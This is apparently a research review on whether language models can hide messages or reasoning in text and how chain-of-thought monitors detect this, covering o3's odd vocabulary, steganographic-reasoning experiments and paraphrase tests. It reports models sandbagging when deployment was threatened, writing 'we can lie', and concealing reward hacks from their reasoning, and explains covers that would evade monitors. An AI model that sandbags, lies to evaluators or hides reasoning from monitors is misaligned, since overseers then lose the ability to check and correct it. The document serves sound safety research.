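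Research on detection has also lagged behind research on hiding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways to hide messages in text and 60 ways to detect them, but lists only five detection methods suited to large language models. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, so evading them is weak evidence that a method would evade a modern detector. The survey lists unrealistic security tests among the field's open problems.

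Senders also have practical problems. The receiver must usually run the same model on the same prompt and get the same probabilities, and small differences between computers can prevent this. The two sides may also split the text into tokens differently. If the sender's model wrote "un" and "happy" as two tokens but the receiver's software reads "unhappy" as one, the rest of the message may come out wrong. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies for mismatched tokens. Three guarantee correct decoding but alter the model's probabilities, which could make the message detectable. Two preserve the probabilities but sometimes fail to decode the message. Only one avoids both faults, and it needs more computing than the simplest alternatives.

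### Combining weak evidence from one sender

Someone who hides messages regularly leaves many items to examine, and pooled steganalysis combines the evidence from all of them.

Suppose a detector gives each item a score. Innocent items average 0 and coded items average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the investigator flags every item that scores above 0.1, the detector will be right only 54% of the time on a balanced test. But if each sender sends 400 items, the standard deviation of a sender's average score is only 0.05. An investigator who flags every sender whose average is above 0.1 will wrongly flag about 2.3% of innocent senders and miss about 2.3% of those who code every item.

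The rarity of senders who hide messages is still a problem, but testing more items from each sender can overcome it. If one sender in 10,000 hides messages, a 2.3% false alarm rate means about 230 innocent senders are flagged for each guilty one. With 900 items from each sender, that number falls to about 14, and with 1,600 it falls below one.

This calculation holds only if the investigator knows which items come from the same sender and the sender codes all of them. If only a tenth were coded, the sender's average score would be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the investigator would need 100 times as many items for the same reliability. Looking for a few unusually high scores would then work better, but that method works badly against a sender who spreads the message thinly over all the items.

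The investigator therefore needs some idea of how the sender spreads the message, which *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG* (2019) treats as a central difficulty. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes one strategy, in which the sender gives each picture a share proportional to what it can safely hold. If three pictures can hold 600, 300 and 100 bits, a sender with a 500-bit message would put 300, 150 and 50 bits in them.

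Pooling also requires the detector's errors to cancel out, and errors caused by mismatch don't. If an innocent person's camera adds 0.2 to the score of every photograph, their average will be the same as a guilty sender's. Examining more photographs will only make the investigator more confident in the wrong answer. To avoid this, the investigator needs innocent items from the same person or from people with similar equipment.

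The first pooling experiments, in 2011 and 2012, compared many users to find the one whose pictures stood out. This doesn't require a fixed standard for an innocent score, but the user who stands out may simply have an unusual camera.

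## Are the strange words in reasoning models a code?

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has the most distinctive writing of the reasoning models. OpenAI does not normally show users the model's raw chain of thought, but it gave access to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies whether models scheme against their developers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) includes excerpts. Much of the reasoning is clipped but readable English, though it also contains passages such as "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", after which the model repeated a few of the same words more than ten times.

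Schoen and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in o3's reasoning and in web text from 2017, before language models wrote much of the web. The pseudonymous forum writer 1a3orn cites their figures in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025). "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as in the web text, and 6,943 times as common in tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. For "overshadow", the multiple reached about 60,000. These multiples are so large partly because the words are rare in ordinary text. If "marinade" normally appears once in ten million words, 8,344 times as often is about once in 1,200.

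In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, first author Bronson Schoen of Apollo said the words began at roughly their normal rates and became far more common during reinforcement learning on problem-solving tasks.

The words "marinade" and "illusions" from o3's reasoning also appear in excerpts from the later models GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates models. GPT-5 began ending sentences with a blank between quotation marks where the last word should be. Apollo found that about 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, and that the foreign words often made sense in context. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, doesn't use the o3 vocabulary at all. Schoen regrets this because outside researchers could otherwise have experimented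 on the vocabulary.

In the same interview, Schoen estimated that o3's strange words make sense about a third of the time. This was an impression from reading a great many transcripts, and he did not describe any count behind it. Asked what "illusions" means when it does make sense, he said that the uses that seem to make sense are the ones closest to ordinary English. He acknowledged a streetlight effect, in which people look where it is easiest to see. His estimate could be too low because readers miss unfamiliar meanings, or too high because they are good at finding sense in vague sentences.

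### How the words may have got there

One explanation is that training rewarded the words by accident. Reinforcement learning reinforces everything the model wrote in a successful attempt, including parts that didn't help. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and then wears them to every important game. If o3 happened to repeat "illusions" shortly before it found some right answers, training would reinforce the repetition along with the good reasoning.

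In a comment on the article, Schoen pointed to a case reported by researchers at Meta. When they trained a coding model, gibberish usually lowered the reward and at first became rarer, but it could increase again once some garbled attempts had succeeded. In another comment, Arun Jose, who has studied illegible reasoning in other models, suggested that meaningless words may still help a little, as filler tokens can.

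1a3orn also suggests that nonsense could help a model move on from an approach that isn't working. A model can't go for a walk when it is stuck, as a person might, but it can write a few hundred tokens of filler, which push the failed approach further back in the text. In one excerpt, o3 kept repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", wrote "Ok I'm going insane", wrote that it should step back, and then returned to the question. This fits the suggestion, but the excerpt would look the same if the repetition were a useless loop that the model eventually got out of.

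Schoen's best guess is that the words first spread for no good reason and that o3 then began to put some of them to use. He compares the result to the notes on his phone, written in a shorthand he can more or less follow later. Nothing in the training rewarded standard English, so the model's shorthand could drift away from it.

Safety training may have made o3's strange vocabulary more repetitive. Schoen later obtained permission to release a few of the model's chains of thought from before this training. They contained unusual terms, but strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer than in the finished model. OpenAI's safety training included examples of reasoning for o3 to imitate, and Schoen now thinks this stage caused most of the extreme repetition, which surprised him. It can't have caused the whole vocabulary, because several of the words were already spreading before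 it began.

These accounts are compatible. A word could start as an accident, become useful in some sentences and later turn into a verbal tic.

### A new language or human shorthand?

Some people expect reinforcement learning to push models towards a private language that packs more thought into fewer tokens. The typology's author later read hundreds of chains of thought from open-weight models and argued against this prediction. The main example was DeepSeek V3.2 solving puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model dropped verbs and spaces, and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

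The model's shorthand saved no tokens, even though it looks like compression. The software that divides text into tokens treats "Dog" as one token and "Dg" as two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and only 89 with the words written out. A language invented to save tokens would not have raised the count, but imitating human note-takers easily could, since people abbreviate to save keystrokes.

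The second piece of evidence was a spelling mistake. A model switched to Chinese for the phrase "also don't know" and used a wrong character with the same pronunciation, *dào*, as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound on a Latin keyboard. Models don't type, so the error very probably came from human writing in the training data.

This is good evidence about DeepSeek's abbreviations, but it doesn't explain o3, because hardly anyone takes notes like "disclaim disclaim illusions". The writer treats o3 as the product of a flawed training process, which OpenAI could fix without making the model less capable. On this view, finding the same words in GPT-5 adds little evidence, because OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning.

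Schoen replied that ordinary words change their meaning during reinforcement learning unless developers act to prevent it, and that this is enough to defeat a monitor. A stranger might be unable to read his phone notes even though every word in them is English. He said nobody was claiming that models invent a language from nothing. He also rejected the suggestion that researchers had picked the weirdest excerpts, since the word counts show that the vocabulary was common even on science questions.

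They also disagree about why other companies' models write more normally. Schoen suspects that those companies' training pushed the reasoning to look normal, intentionally or not. One critic objected that this makes his view impossible to refute, because strange reasoning supports it and normal reasoning can always be explained by undisclosed training. The objection is fair as long as companies keep their methods secret. Someone could test Schoen's view by training several models from a known starting point, with no pressure on their wording, and checking whether the meanings of their words drift.

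### Do the words have stable meanings?

An analyst of an argot looks for a meaning that fits every use of a word, then checks it against new examples. The best candidates for this method in o3's vocabulary are words that hardly look strange. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how o3 reasoned about whoever might be grading or supervising it, and found that it often called them "watchers", a "scoreboard" or an "aggregator". One passage reads, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests."

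Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared versions of o3 from different points in its training, using a language model to judge what each of these words referred to. The words were rare early in training but became more common, and a larger share of them came to refer to something outside the story the model had been given. In a test scenario about a water company, for example, "watchers" might refer to the company's inspectors early in training and to the people evaluating the model later on.

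This change may be partly due to o3 writing more about its evaluators. Over the same period, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that mentions its evaluators more often will also call them "watchers" more often, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. Both the inspectors and the evaluators are people who watch, so this use is closer to office jargon than to a code word like *umbrella* for a phone. A monitor could still misread it by assuming the watchers were characters in the story.

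"Redwood" has drifted further from its literal meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 used the name for almost anything related to safety research, deception or evaluation. In five alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". GPT-5 also wrongly attributed tests to Redwood. A reader who took the name literally would be wrong about who was running the test, but right that the model was treating the situation as a test.

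The meaning of "myself" is disputed. Schoen thinks o3 often uses it for the part of itself that writes the reasoning, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which answers the user. His clearest examples come from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The model reasoned that its opponent was probably ChatGPT, whose training would make it cooperate, so "myself" could betray it. Another reader of the transcripts found most uses of "myself" interchangeable with "I" or "we". OpenAI could release only a few of the relevant transcripts, so outsiders can't check which interpretation fits better.

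The more conspicuous words have less consistent meanings. Apollo's researchers first hoped to compile a dictionary of them, but found that the meanings depended too much on context. Schoen says "illusions" never seems to mean something unrelated, such as a truck, but it doesn't consistently mean deception either. "Disclaim" sometimes works as a normal verb. In one passage, o3 wrote that ChatGPT is "designed to disclaim illusions of oversight", apparently meaning that it would deny being monitored. Elsewhere the two words appear together without context that explains either.

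"Marinade" is the hardest to interpret because it mostly appears with the same words. In one set of transcripts, 100 of its 114 occurrences were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Argot words usually appear in ordinary sentences, which is how an analyst can tell that a *grollet* is something a thief can take off a porter. A fixed phrase made of equally obscure words provides no such clues, and seeing it a hundred times adds little information.

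Asking the models what these words mean hasn't helped. When someone told GPT-5 that it often wrote "marinade" and asked what it meant by the word, it said it meant an essential requirement, something to be "soaked in" to the solution. That could be right, but a model can invent a plausible explanation for almost any word. Someone else asked o3 to think about a string of its own favourite words until it worked out what they meant. It tried initials and synonyms, repeatedly wrote out the string without noticing that this was the text it was supposed to explain, then tried a shift cipher. Schoen points out that a model may still be able to use the words in its own reasoning even if it can't explain them when a user presents them.

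The evidence suggests that the models use a small, loose jargon for graders and tests, and that the other strange words have at most a vague meaning. Word counts are a poor way to find the jargon. Comparing o3's reasoning with web text made "disclaim" and "illusions" obvious, but these were the least informative words. OpenAI reports that it had to read extensively by hand to spot "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator".

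### Garbled reasoning in other models

Outsiders can't run experiments on o3's reasoning, so Jose studied models that anyone can download. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), he gave several of them difficult science questions and had GPT-4o score how hard their reasoning was to read. GPT-4o often rated the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ-32B as hard to read. One R1 passage included the words "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products".

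Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, he cut off QwQ's reasoning where it started to become illegible and had the model answer from what was left. Its accuracy fell, which suggests that the discarded text had been helping. But the cut also removed any later readable reasoning and the extra computation that more tokens allow. To separate these effects, one would have to compare this drop in accuracy with the drop from cutting equally long stretches of readable reasoning.

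In another test, Jose collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. Overall, he found very little correlation between legibility and correctness, although clearer attempts did better on some questions and worse on others.

The R1 results then ran into trouble. Many companies run downloadable models for paying customers, and some of them set the software up badly. Nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, suspected that this had happened to the R1 service that Jose used, and ran his code again with a different company. On the same questions, the results were much better:

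| R1's results | Jose's provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new chains of thought was gibberish. On the questions where the original reasoning had been hardest to read, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. The improvement in accuracy matters because clearer reasoning alone could mean only that the two services ran R1 with different, equally good settings. The service that also gives better answers is more likely to be running the model properly.

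*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports a second failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result and raises doubts about the scoring. GPT-4o gave worse scores to reasoning that switched between languages, even when it stayed coherent, and to confused reasoning that was easy to follow. Other models given the same instructions gave different scores.

Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that the paper had not supported some of its claims. He still thinks the models got some use out of illegible text, and suspects, without much confidence, that the QwQ results depended less on the provider. He also argues that garbled reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning but still better than none. If so, a monitor would miss text that helped the model. Nostalgebraist accepts the distinction but suspects that R1's gibberish didn't help even in this weaker sense, though nobody has tested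 this.

Faulty software therefore probably explains most of R1's gibberish. It is a poor explanation for o3's strange passages, because OpenAI ran o3 itself and the passages reuse a small set of words, whereas the broken R1 service produced something closer to a random selection from the model's whole vocabulary.

### Does o3 need the words?

People who share an argot communicate less well if they lose its words. 1a3orn uses the same idea to distinguish between three explanations for the strange words in o3's reasoning. If the words are an efficient private language, removing them should hurt o3's performance a great deal. If they are accidental habits, removing them should make little or no difference. If they help the model get unstuck, the drop in performance should be somewhere in between.

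Nobody has published the results of such a test on o3. They would be hard to interpret, since, as Jose points out, a model might do worse simply because the altered text was unfamiliar. A useful comparison would be to remove some ordinary words that o3 writes equally often and see whether its performance drops as much.

Indirect evidence suggests that the long repetitions contribute little to the model's reasoning. While trying to explain its own vocabulary, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. Even if those copies did something for the model, they are unlikely to have carried 14 times as much information as one. Schoen agrees that such loops are probably useless, but he thinks removing "myself" or "Redwood" from a sentence about the model's situation would change its reasoning. He told The Cognitive Revolution he would bet that, overall, the strange vocabulary is much closer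 to noise than to elaborate steganography, though with some signal in it.

An informal experiment seemed to show that o3 ignores the strange words. A user asked it to design a sudoku and inserted phrases such as "marinade disclaim illusions" into the request. o3 worked on the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the odd phrase. The user tentatively concluded that words like "marinade" work as padding, nudging the model's internal state without carrying meaning as ordinary words do.

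The experiment is too weak to establish this. A puzzle with a glitch theme is easier to imagine than one with a "disclaim" theme, so o3 may have had more reason to mention the second phrase. When another user repeated the second request, o3 said only that it wanted few digits for a "glitchy feel". Given a version with rough synonyms, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", o3 made one brief comment, which misread the request. These users also saw only summaries of o3's reasoning, which could have left out a remark about the strange words. And a model might ignore a word in a user's message but still rely on it in its own notes.

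We therefore don't know whether o3 needs any of this vocabulary to reach its answers. A few of the words plausibly help, since o3 sometimes uses them sensibly, but the loops make it very unlikely that all of them do.

### Are the words meant to hide anything?

o3 used "marinade" about 20% more often on science questions than in alignment tests. If it used strange words to hide its thoughts, one would expect the reverse, since it would have more to hide in the alignment tests. 1a3orn treats this as evidence against concealment, and Schoen says the strange vocabulary as a whole was more frequent on the science questions, even after allowing for the length of the reasoning. A very careful schemer might use the words everywhere so that their frequency revealed nothing, but nothing else about o3's reasoning suggests that much care.

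The content of the reasoning is stronger evidence against a code. In the passage about appearing plausible to "watchers", o3 had just written that it could sabotage the task by giving poor predictions. In another test, it wrote, "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie". A monitor could easily flag either passage. People who use a code to hide a crime normally use it for the crime itself, as Colin did when he sold phones as umbrellas, but o3 put the incriminating part in plain English.

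There is also no obvious way reinforcement learning could have taught o3 to hide its thoughts, as long as nobody penalised it for what its reasoning contained. The later safety training did act on the reasoning, so it could in principle have taught some concealment. But "watchers" and the other terms for graders were spreading before that stage, and the loops that the safety training seems to have encouraged make the text look more suspicious. The available evidence is clearly against deliberate concealment in o3, but we can infer much less from it about models whose reasoning reads smoothly. Schoen worries more about those models, because training that makes reasoning look acceptable could also teach a model to leave out what it is really doing.

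Strange wording can make a model's misbehaviour harder to confirm, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Schoen says the slowest part of Apollo's work with OpenAI was probably checking every apparent case of misbehaviour for an innocent explanation. Some tests looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. In 50% or 60% of cases, o3 gave five or more reasons for what it did, including that the instructions confused it or that the user wanted it to fail. Closer reading could not show which reason mattered, so the researchers varied the consequences of a high score. The model sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities, but not when it threatened something else.

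## Can current models reason in a hidden code?

Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, according to Schulz and colleagues. This may be because ordinary training gives models too little incentive to hide their reasoning, because models lack control over what they write in their chain of thought, or because the skill is hard to learn. In experiments published in September 2026, the researchers tested the last explanation by teaching models to reason steganographically.

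The researchers switched off the models' CoT, so that poor control over it couldn't cause a failure, and had them hide a simple bookkeeping calculation, such as a running total, in the answer to an unrelated question. The model had to record each intermediate result in its answer in a form that a program could read back, while GPT-5-mini scored how suspicious the answer looked. For comparison, the researchers also tested messaging, for which they supplied the numbers, and openly encoded reasoning.

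### Hiding, computing and doing both

The main reinforcement-learning run used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The model had to record five values, each 0 or 1, so guessing would be right half the time. It learned openly encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps, both with near-perfect accuracy. Steganographic reasoning stalled, with only 69% of the hidden values correct after 760 steps.

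Even 69% overstates what the model had learned. The model got the first value right but was close to guessing from the third onwards. Someone who knew the first two values and tossed a coin for the other three would average 70%. Schulz and colleagues think that models in this position work out the first few values in their activations and then write them down, which is only messaging. To reason in the text, the model would have to read each hidden value back and use it to calculate the next.

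Eight leading models showed the same pattern when given instructions and examples but no training. Several could hide numbers accurately without arousing suspicion when the researchers supplied the numbers, but essentially none could when they had to calculate the numbers themselves. The models also struggled to reason in a code they didn't have to disguise. On the harder of two calculations, only GPT-5.5 did better with this encoded reasoning than with no written reasoning.

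Supervised training is an easier test, because the model imitates finished examples instead of discovering the behaviour by trial and error. The researchers used two calculations: a running sum and a shell game in which the model tracks a ball under five moving cups. They counted the training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right.

| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
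|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Every model learned openly encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging. Two of the five failures, including the run with Inkling, the largest model, are weak evidence because the researchers stopped those runs after only twice the steps messaging had needed. The results are also hard to predict from one task to another. For example, gpt-oss-120B learned to hide its reasoning for the shell game but not for the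 running sum.

### Why the combination is harder

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning requires a model to do too much at once. A model produces each token in one pass through its layers. In the fruit salad example, a model given the running totals only has to look up the next one and name the matching fruit in a sentence that reads like a recipe. A model calculating openly in nonsense words has to recall what its last word stood for, add the next number and find the new word, but it doesn't have to write a recipe. In steganographic reasoning, the model has to do this calculation and keep the text reading like a recipe in the same pass. Models can do each part separately, but they may lack the internal machinery to do them together. Long supervised training can apparently build that machinery in some models.

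The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, since they didn't design the experiments to test it. It does fit their one clear exception, a cover task that required many arbitrary choices. The model could pick whichever option suited the code without making the answer worse, so at those points the cover required no reasoning.

With that cover, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 hidden values correctly when given only instructions and examples. It then gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46%, about chance, when it couldn't write any reasoning. The other eight models in this test failed. In reinforcement learning with the same kind of cover, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from chance to perfect accuracy in about twenty steps.

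Those training runs rewarded the model for each correct hidden value, which no developer would do by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer. The small Qwen model never did better than guessing, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was always right by step 30. It had begun to use the hidden record without being directly rewarded for it. This is the most worrying result in the study, because ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards final answers. But the result doesn't show that a code would arise by itself, since the researchers had told the model which code to use.

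An agent makes many arbitrary choices as it works. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices, and they give variable names as an example, since a programmer could call the same quantity *total*, *result* or *x*.

### Evidence that the models used the hidden text

GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have done the convenient task's calculation in its activations and only written down the values afterwards. If it could calculate without writing, it should have scored much better than 46% when it wrote nothing.

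The test in which the researchers corrupted one hidden value also suggests that the successful models relied on the text. Some of them ignored the change and wrote the correct value, but only near the beginning. The unsuccessful models had also got only the first few values right, so these models can probably calculate only about that far without using the text.

The shell game provides a more theoretical argument. A transformer can add up a list of numbers in parallel, so a correct running sum doesn't prove that it used its written reasoning. Computer scientists believe the shell game can't be shortened this way, because the effect of each move depends on where the ball already is. A model with a fixed number of layers should therefore eventually lose track of the ball unless it writes down the ball's position. But the argument applies to very long games, so it doesn't show whether a particular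 model needs to write after ten moves.

Schulz and colleagues find their results reassuring because they gave the models far more help than a model would get in practice, and the calculations were much simpler than planning an escape. The results are less reassuring about the most capable models. The researchers could afford to train only models below the frontier, and they tested the leading ones with just instructions and examples. In settings where stronger and weaker models differed, the stronger model learned to reason in hidden text. The researchers would like the leading companies to repeat the training on their own models.

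### What models can do without training

*NEST*, by the independent researcher Artem Karpov, also tested hiding a message separately from hiding and reasoning at the same time. Karpov gave 34 models a sequence of numbers to conceal in an answer to an everyday question. Most did badly, but Claude Opus 4.5 concealed sequences of eight single digits without an error, and a Claude Sonnet 4.6 monitor detected only about 1% of its single-digit messages. In the wider test, which included larger numbers, Opus 4.5 got 79% of the numbers right when the sequence had eight digits in total, 46% at ten digits and 12% at fifty.

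Karpov then asked five models to solve a hidden problem as well. He chose problems that each model could solve with an ordinary CoT but not by answering immediately. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 meaningless tokens. The last condition excludes any benefit from filler tokens alone. No model succeeded in more than 11% of attempts on any type of problem, and most scored zero.

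Meaningless tokens helped the models more than hidden reasoning did. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the tokens that it didn't solve with hidden reasoning, and none with hidden reasoning that it didn't solve with the tokens. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 14 problems only with the tokens and 11 only with hidden reasoning.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model can't hide its reasoning. Some of the models in Karpov's test refused to hide anything, and others ignored the instruction and reasoned openly. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their tests because those models often refuse. A refusal is a good sign about a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model has the ability. Karpov concluded that monitors didn't yet need to guard against steganographic reasoning that a prompt could elicit. GPT-5.5's later success shows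 that this conclusion depends on the cover as well as the model.

Guo, Sleight and Roger studied openly encoded reasoning in *All Code, No Thought*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested ten models on 28 ciphers and found that the models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in their training data. *NEST* describes the results as strong evidence that current models can reason accurately only in the simplest ciphers.

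Schulz and colleagues' models learned openly encoded reasoning easily, but they needed code words for only two to five possible values, while a cipher for general reasoning has to carry any thought the model might need. The link with training data also helps monitors, because the monitoring model has probably seen any cipher that appears often on the web. It would not have this advantage against a code that the reasoning model acquired during its own training.

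### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can hide a calculation in its answer might still be unable to hide one in its CoT. A test called CoT-Control measures how well models can control their CoT by giving them ordinary problems along with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. The reasoning followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of attempts, depending on the model.

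The models usually understood the instruction. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores slightly. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that improved control, but the gains mostly disappeared when the type of instruction changed.

OpenAI acknowledges that following a harmless instruction is only a proxy for evading a monitor. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lower case might still be able to avoid mentioning a theft. Steganographic reasoning also takes more than leaving a subject out, because the model has to keep reasoning about it in some other form. Nobody knew why the scores were so low, so there was no good reason to expect them to stay low. OpenAI treated the test as an early warning and said it would publish scores for its future leading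 models.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reported in October that it controlled its CoT better than any other current model. Nobody had noticed this when Google released it, because CoT-Control didn't exist yet. Cheng added that even weaker Gemini models generally had better control than OpenAI's. The 15.4% maximum therefore applied only to the models OpenAI had tested, and control doesn't simply follow from capability.

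The effect of training is also less clear than it first appeared. In OpenAI's March results, larger open models had somewhat better control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also reduced it in one small mathematics model, whose score fell by a factor of more than ten. But in November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. The March result from a single model is therefore no longer a reason to hope that further training will keep control low.

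The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest the same. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying report, Taylor and colleagues write that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". One of these properties is models' poor control over what their reasoning includes. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggle to do so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words.

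That remaining weakness is useful because the safety argument from silence is meant for tasks that need a lot of written reasoning. But the institute tested only models given explicit instructions, and it gave no figures for how often models shape their reasoning in ordinary use. Its tests therefore measured whether models can control their reasoning on request, not whether they tend to do so unasked.

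### What happens when training penalises the words

Developers who find that a model's CoT contains plans to cheat could be tempted to train it not to write such things. The model can then stop writing about cheating but still cheat. The clearest figures come from section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, as quoted by Cheng. Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning text and was not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

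During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were about 1,260 at the end. Of these, the number that the reasoning didn't mention would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have thought hacking was declining.

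Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that most of the change in the other run came from the pressure on the reasoning, rather than from the model no longer needing to think about the trick. However, two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model.

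*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from 2025, found that including a monitor's verdict in the reward could make agents both more capable and better behaved, as long as the training pressure was light. But Schulz and colleagues note that such training also taught a model to obscure the reasoning that the monitor penalised. Nobody showed that the model was still using that reasoning in a disguised form.

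So far, this kind of pressure has mostly led models to leave things out or give misleading explanations, with little sign of steganography. *NEST* cites work by Anthropic in which prompting and training models to get past a monitor mainly led them to invent innocent justifications. It also cites an experiment in which Fabien Roger penalised a small Qwen model for legible reasoning, and the model did not develop a cipher.

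## Which tests reveal a code that reading misses?

Someone who reads a model's reasoning and finds nothing odd can still test it for a code. One way is to reword the text and see whether the model does worse. Another is to give the text to a second model and see whether it helps that model less than it helps the first. Both tests can work on text that looks normal because they measure how much the text helps the model reading it.

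### Censors who changed the wording

Rewording can break a hidden message without anyone having to find it. Anderson (1996), in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, describes how American postal censors in the Second World War deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. They did this without knowing whether a row of X's or the time on a watch stood for a number.

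Censors also rephrased telegrams. In one case, the story goes, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "Is father dead or deceased?" The two words mean the same thing, so the question makes sense only if the sender and recipient had agreed on a special meaning for one of them. The censor's change had garbled the coded message, and the reply revealed that a code existed.

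The story is poorly documented. Anderson gives no source for it and doesn't name the censor or the people exchanging telegrams. *On the limits of steganography*, which Anderson wrote two years later with Fabien Petitcolas, repeats the story with a single reference and dates it only to the twentieth century. The story may be true, but it is safer as an illustration than as evidence that the method caught anyone.

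Anderson also describes a code that rewording would destroy. Alice's computer uses a secret key to calculate one bit, a 0 or a 1, from the exact wording of each sentence in her letter. It beeps when the bit is wrong for her message, which happens for about half the sentences, and she rewrites the sentence until the bit is right. If a censor then rewords the whole letter, its ordinary news about food and family survives, but each hidden bit has an even chance of being wrong, so Bob receives noise.

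### Rewording a model's reasoning

The same test works on a model in principle. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems when it continues from its own notes, but only 60 when it continues from a paraphrase with the same meaning. The original wording or formatting must then have carried something that helped with the other 20. For example, the model might use a numbered list to store a 1 and a bulleted list to store a 0, then use that bit several paragraphs later.

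The most direct paraphrase test would reword each paragraph as soon as the model has written it. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Fabien Roger (2025) reports trying something like this at Anthropic, which seemed to distract the model. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without rewording them, lowered its accuracy by 7% on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. If the model had done worse after a paraphrase, Roger couldn't have told whether the paraphrase had removed a code or the interruption had distracted the model.

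He therefore paraphrased finished reasoning and trained other models to imitate it. He started with 10,000 pieces of reasoning in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote them, with instructions to standardise the style and use common formatting. Roger also left some randomness in the paraphraser's word choice, so that a feature of the originals wouldn't always become the same feature in the paraphrases. He discarded about a tenth of the pairs because the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter than the original.

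Roger then took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning in which a code might develop. He trained one copy on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Each copy worked through MATH problems using its own reasoning, and he compared how often they were right. If the original reasoning contained a useful code, only the copy trained on it could learn that code, because the paraphraser would have scrambled it. The copy trained on the paraphrases should therefore do worse.

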